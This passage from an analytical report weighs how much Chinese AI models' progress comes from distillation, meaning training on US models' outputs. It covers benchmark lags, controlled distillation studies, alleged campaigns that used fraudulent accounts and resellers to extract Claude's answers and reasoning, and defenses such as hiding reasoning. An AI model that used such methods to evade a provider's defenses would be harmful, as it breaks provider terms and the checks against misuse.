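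Such a delay immediately makes the gap in points smaller than it would have been, because the best US score stays lower. It changes the backward-looking lag only months later, when a Chinese model matches the delayed US model. Delays in late 2026 could therefore make Chinese developers appear to catch up in 2027.

Anthropic has slowed down in a different way. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

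The pause in releases could shrink the public lag but not the true lag. The delay to pretraining could also shorten the true lag, by up to six weeks if Anthropic would otherwise have set the frontier. But OpenAI and Google can keep training during the delay, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

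K3's July ranking may have benefited from delays to US releases. At the time, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 but were holding them back because of legal uncertainty about models with dangerous capabilities. Both companies released models with those names within about three months, and both scored well above K3. This fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, since the companies may still have been training or improving the models in July.

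### What trend do the data support?

The apparent trend in the lag depends on the starting point. On the ECI, R1 was one to four months behind in January 2025 and K3 was about five months behind in July 2026, which suggests the lag has grown. If the comparison starts with V3.2 in December 2025, the lag has shrunk by about two months.

Release-day lags show little sign of a trend since late 2025. They averaged 6.6 months for K2 Thinking, V3.2 and K2.5, and 6.1 months for GLM-5.1, K2.6 and K3. This half-month difference means little, because the uncertainty in K3's score alone could move its lag by about two months in either direction.

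Trend lines through many models also conflict. On the ECI, scaling01 found a lag of 6.1 months in July and no projected date for Chinese models to catch up. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag was 2.9 months, and Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027. Agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models have improved fastest, make up 58% of that index. The index is also capped at 100, which makes convergence more likely.

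The pace of individual companies doesn't suggest a general Chinese advantage either:

| Developer | ECI points gained per year, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18, or 25 with Mythos Preview |
| Z.ai | 16 |
| OpenAI | 14 |
| Moonshot | 14 |

Z.ai was improving slightly faster than OpenAI, but no Chinese company was improving as fast as Anthropic. These estimates came before Fable 5.2, which raised the record by another five points in November.

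The ECI data best fit a release-day lag of roughly five to eight months since late 2025, possibly declining slightly in 2026. Chinese models have come much closer in coding and office work, where K3 and K3.1 Pro trailed by weeks on some measures and led on others. They remain further behind in hacking and the hardest mathematics and science. The jump in US scores in November could be the start of a longer lag, but one month is too little to tell, and Moonshot's next model could match much of that gain.

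## How much of the catch-up comes from training on US models' outputs

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger American models. If most of their catch-up came from distillation, it would stall short of the frontier, because distillation requires a stronger model that already exists. More efficient methods that they developed themselves would not limit them in this way.

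Suppose an American developer releases a model on January 1. A Chinese developer takes a month to collect the model's answers and two more months to train on them. It can't release the resulting model before April 1, however many chips it has. If the American developer had finished its model three months before releasing it, the copied skills would reach users at least six months after the American developer had them.

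The limit applies to copied skills, and a developer can improve its model further after copying. Nathan Lambert noted in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that a model trained on another model's outputs can overtake it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert attributed largely to distillation from internal versions of Opus.

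### What a stronger model can teach

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities its teacher gives to each possible next token. Lambert pointed out that US companies' services don't reveal the information this requires. Developers without access to the teacher itself can still learn from it in three ways:

| What the developer collects | What it saves | What the developer still has to do |
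|---|---|---|
| Answers | Paying experts to write examples, or generating and checking many attempts | Find good questions and train on the answers |
| Reasoning traces, the steps behind each answer | Much of the early trial and error in learning to reason | Improve the reasoning through reinforcement learning |
| Grades for its own model's answers | Building a separate grading model | Generate all the answers being graded |

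A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the first method is appealing because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it whenever it trains a model (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.

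Distillation saves much less compute in reinforcement learning, where generating answers takes most of the compute and the model has to learn from its own attempts. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra argued in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied examples mainly give a model a starting point and that the big improvements come afterwards. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already learned to reason without such examples, though less efficiently.

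In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert similarly thought distillation helps most in the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, especially when a developer enters a new field. He doubted that Chinese developers use the strongest US models as graders on a large scale, because it would cost too much and the grades would help only modestly.

### How much students gain in controlled tests

DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI compared their scores with R1's:

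| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second largest | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third largest | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored within ten points of R1 on every test, although R1 is much larger, with 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest achieved most of R1's score in easier mathematics but less than half of it in hard mathematics and science.

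The compute savings varied as much as the scores. To reach a given score, the student models needed several times less pretraining compute on GPQA and at least a hundred times less on MATH, so a single benchmark can make distillation look far more powerful than it is. Epoch AI found weaker evidence of a several-fold saving across broader sets of tasks. For instance, the American open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

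Other studies found similar limits. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small student model on the outputs of commercial frontier models. The student improved a lot at easy mathematics but only a little at hard mathematics. It learned more from the frontier models' reasoning than from their answers alone.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested a method in which the student model writes its own attempts and learns from the teacher model's feedback on them. Distillation raised the accuracy of a majority vote among the student's answers from 66% to 79% for a student with 4 billion parameters, but left it at 40% for one with 0.6 billion.

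These student models are tiny compared with Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which have more than a trillion parameters and can probably absorb much more. A large developer is more likely to run short of good questions. Lambert said finding them is now often the hardest part, particularly when each needs a realistic environment for the model to work in.

### The allegations

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had detected new methods designed to evade its defenses, and according to Just Security, it attributed these methods to DeepSeek employees.

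Anthropic published more detailed accusations 11 days later. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, they collected answers and reasoning, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses.

Anthropic identified the companies partly through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting outputs. Within 24 hours of the release of a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to it. The evidence is quite specific, but outsiders can't inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

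In June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign to extract Claude's capabilities. They allegedly generated over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that these companies had used billions of tokens on US models since late 2024. They called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

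The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" but didn't accuse the government of directing them.

Some Chinese models also call themselves Claude. Lambert attributed this to training on Claude's outputs, which regularly include the name. This is evidence that developers used such data, but not of how much the data helped.

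### The Chinese reply

At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told their US counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

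Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. The dispute is mainly about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

American companies also learn from Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) found that prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could do this legally.

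Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found disagreement about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Were there enough queries to matter?

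Lambert estimated that an exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Applying that range to all of Anthropic's allegations gives these totals:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

Even the largest total is only about 2% of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. These exchanges couldn't have replaced pretraining, so Chinese developers still had to build strong base models themselves.

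The totals are much larger relative to the data used for fine-tuning. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be reasonable for a larger effort. MiniMax and Alibaba could therefore have collected enough to improve their models meaningfully.

Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for V4. That may be a little too dismissive, because about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1 into smaller models, according to Epoch AI. But DeepSeek's exchanges may have been much shorter than the range assumes, since DeepSeek used some only to have Claude grade answers.

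The counts could be too low or too high. They leave out exchanges that Anthropic missed and all exchanges with other US companies' models. But they may include some ordinary use, because the resellers that supplied access mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Developers also discard many of the answers they collect instead of training on them.

The release dates raise doubts about the allegation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, and restrictions on it began three days after its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come too late to affect K3. Moonshot could still have used older Claude models for K3, and it had more time to use Fable 5 for K3.1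 Pro.

### Are Chinese models weakest where US companies filter outputs?

If Chinese developers depend on US models' outputs, their own models should be weakest at tasks that US models refuse to do. K3 fits this prediction in hacking, scoring less than half as high as the best US models on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that Moonshot could copy Claude's programming ability but not its most advanced hacking ability, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. The evaluators switched off those filters when they tested the US models.

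But K3 was also weak at very hard mathematics, and K3.1 Pro trailed at physics research, two fields where US companies don't generally block questions. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did badly on PortBench, which tests ordinary programming work. Chinese models seem to struggle with long, difficult tasks whether or not US companies block them.

Chinese developers may also put less effort into offensive hacking, since few customers need it. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to attack software before publishing it. The hacking gap is therefore weak evidence of dependence on US outputs. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese models also trailed in other fields that US companies filter, such as advanced virology, but did well in unfiltered fields that are equally difficult.

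### What restrictions have changed

US companies have tried to limit distillation mainly by closing accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said the company was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" for facilitating distillation (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

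US AI companies have limited legal help against distillation. US export controls didn't cover unauthorized distillation when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about the Alibaba case in June. The September advisory recommended that companies share intelligence and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation could then get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

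Hiding a model's reasoning makes it somewhat harder to train another model on its outputs. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defenses with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. Removing the reasoning cut the study's measure of distillation effectiveness on a mathematics benchmark to 46% of its undefended level, but made little difference on the other two benchmarks, one of them in coding. The other defenses barely affected learning on any benchmark. Allouah and colleagues found that a student can still learn something from the shortened reasoning that companies show customers.

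The restrictions have had no visible effect on the lag so far. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the release-day lag has changed little since late 2025 and remains close to the average Epoch AI found for the period since 2023, which began well before the alleged campaigns.

This doesn't prove that Chinese developers can do without US outputs, because they may never have lost access. The alleged Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic announced stronger defenses and was larger than the three earlier ones combined. Distillation may also have kept the lag from growing as the US added chips.

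A complete cutoff from US models' outputs might still have only a temporary effect. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that a cutoff would hurt independent developers most, while companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. US developers already pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge thought Chinese developers could hire enough experts at home to do the same, and that they prefer distillation mainly because it is much cheaper and easier.

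In April 2026, Kratsios argued that models built on distillation might not hold up over time as US companies got better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). US companies could undermine these models sooner by withholding their own best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But selling access to models is basic to their business, and Lambert doubted that any leading developer would soon stop.

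### Methods that Chinese developers published first

A model's answers can teach another model how to behave, but they reveal little about how the first model's developer built it. DeepSeek was the first to publish methods such as compressed attention, sparse attention and GRPO, so it couldn't have learned them by questioning Claude. These methods account for much of the compute it saves.

Chinese developers also learn from each other. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* quotes people in the industry as saying that DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier and other Chinese companies then catch up through post-training. Some described this as a more efficient way of "copying the homework" than distillation. This can't explain all the Chinese progress, because Moonshot and others pretrain their own models, though even those companies can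 borrow DeepSeek's published designs.

A developer can design an efficient model using original methods and still distill heavily by fine-tuning it on Claude's answers. DeepSeek may have done both.

### Dividing the credit

Epoch AI made the most careful attempt to separate distillation from other sources of efficiency. It guessed that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

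Chhabra's estimate is broadly similar to Epoch AI's. He put the US lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the extra six to nine months correspond to a 3.5- to 6.4-fold saving in compute. The agreement only modestly supports either estimate, because Epoch AI described its figure as a weak guess and Chhabra works for a company that wants tighter restrictions.

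Whether a saving of that size is needed to explain the lag depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table applies the lag formula to a tenfold US advantage in compute that quadruples or quintuples each year:

| Compute saved by distillation | Lag if compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold a year | Lag if compute grows fivefold and efficiency tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 7 months |
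| Threefold | 6 months | 4 months |
| Fivefold | 3 months | 2 months |

Since late 2025, Chinese models have trailed US models by roughly five to eight months, measured by release date. If algorithmic progress is slower, a threefold compute saving from distillation would explain that lag well, and losing access to US outputs could add about five months to it. If progress is faster, the formula gives a seven-month lag even without distillation.

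The US official may therefore be right that distillation is the main reason for the catch-up, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Chinese developers still needed their own base models and large reinforcement-learning runs, and the lag grew during 2025 even though the alleged campaigns were already under way. Distillation seems more likely to have shortened the lag by a few months, with the largest gains in coding and agent work, which Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax targeted.

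Lambert expects training on US models' outputs to contribute less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. Chinese developers would then need more chips of their own.
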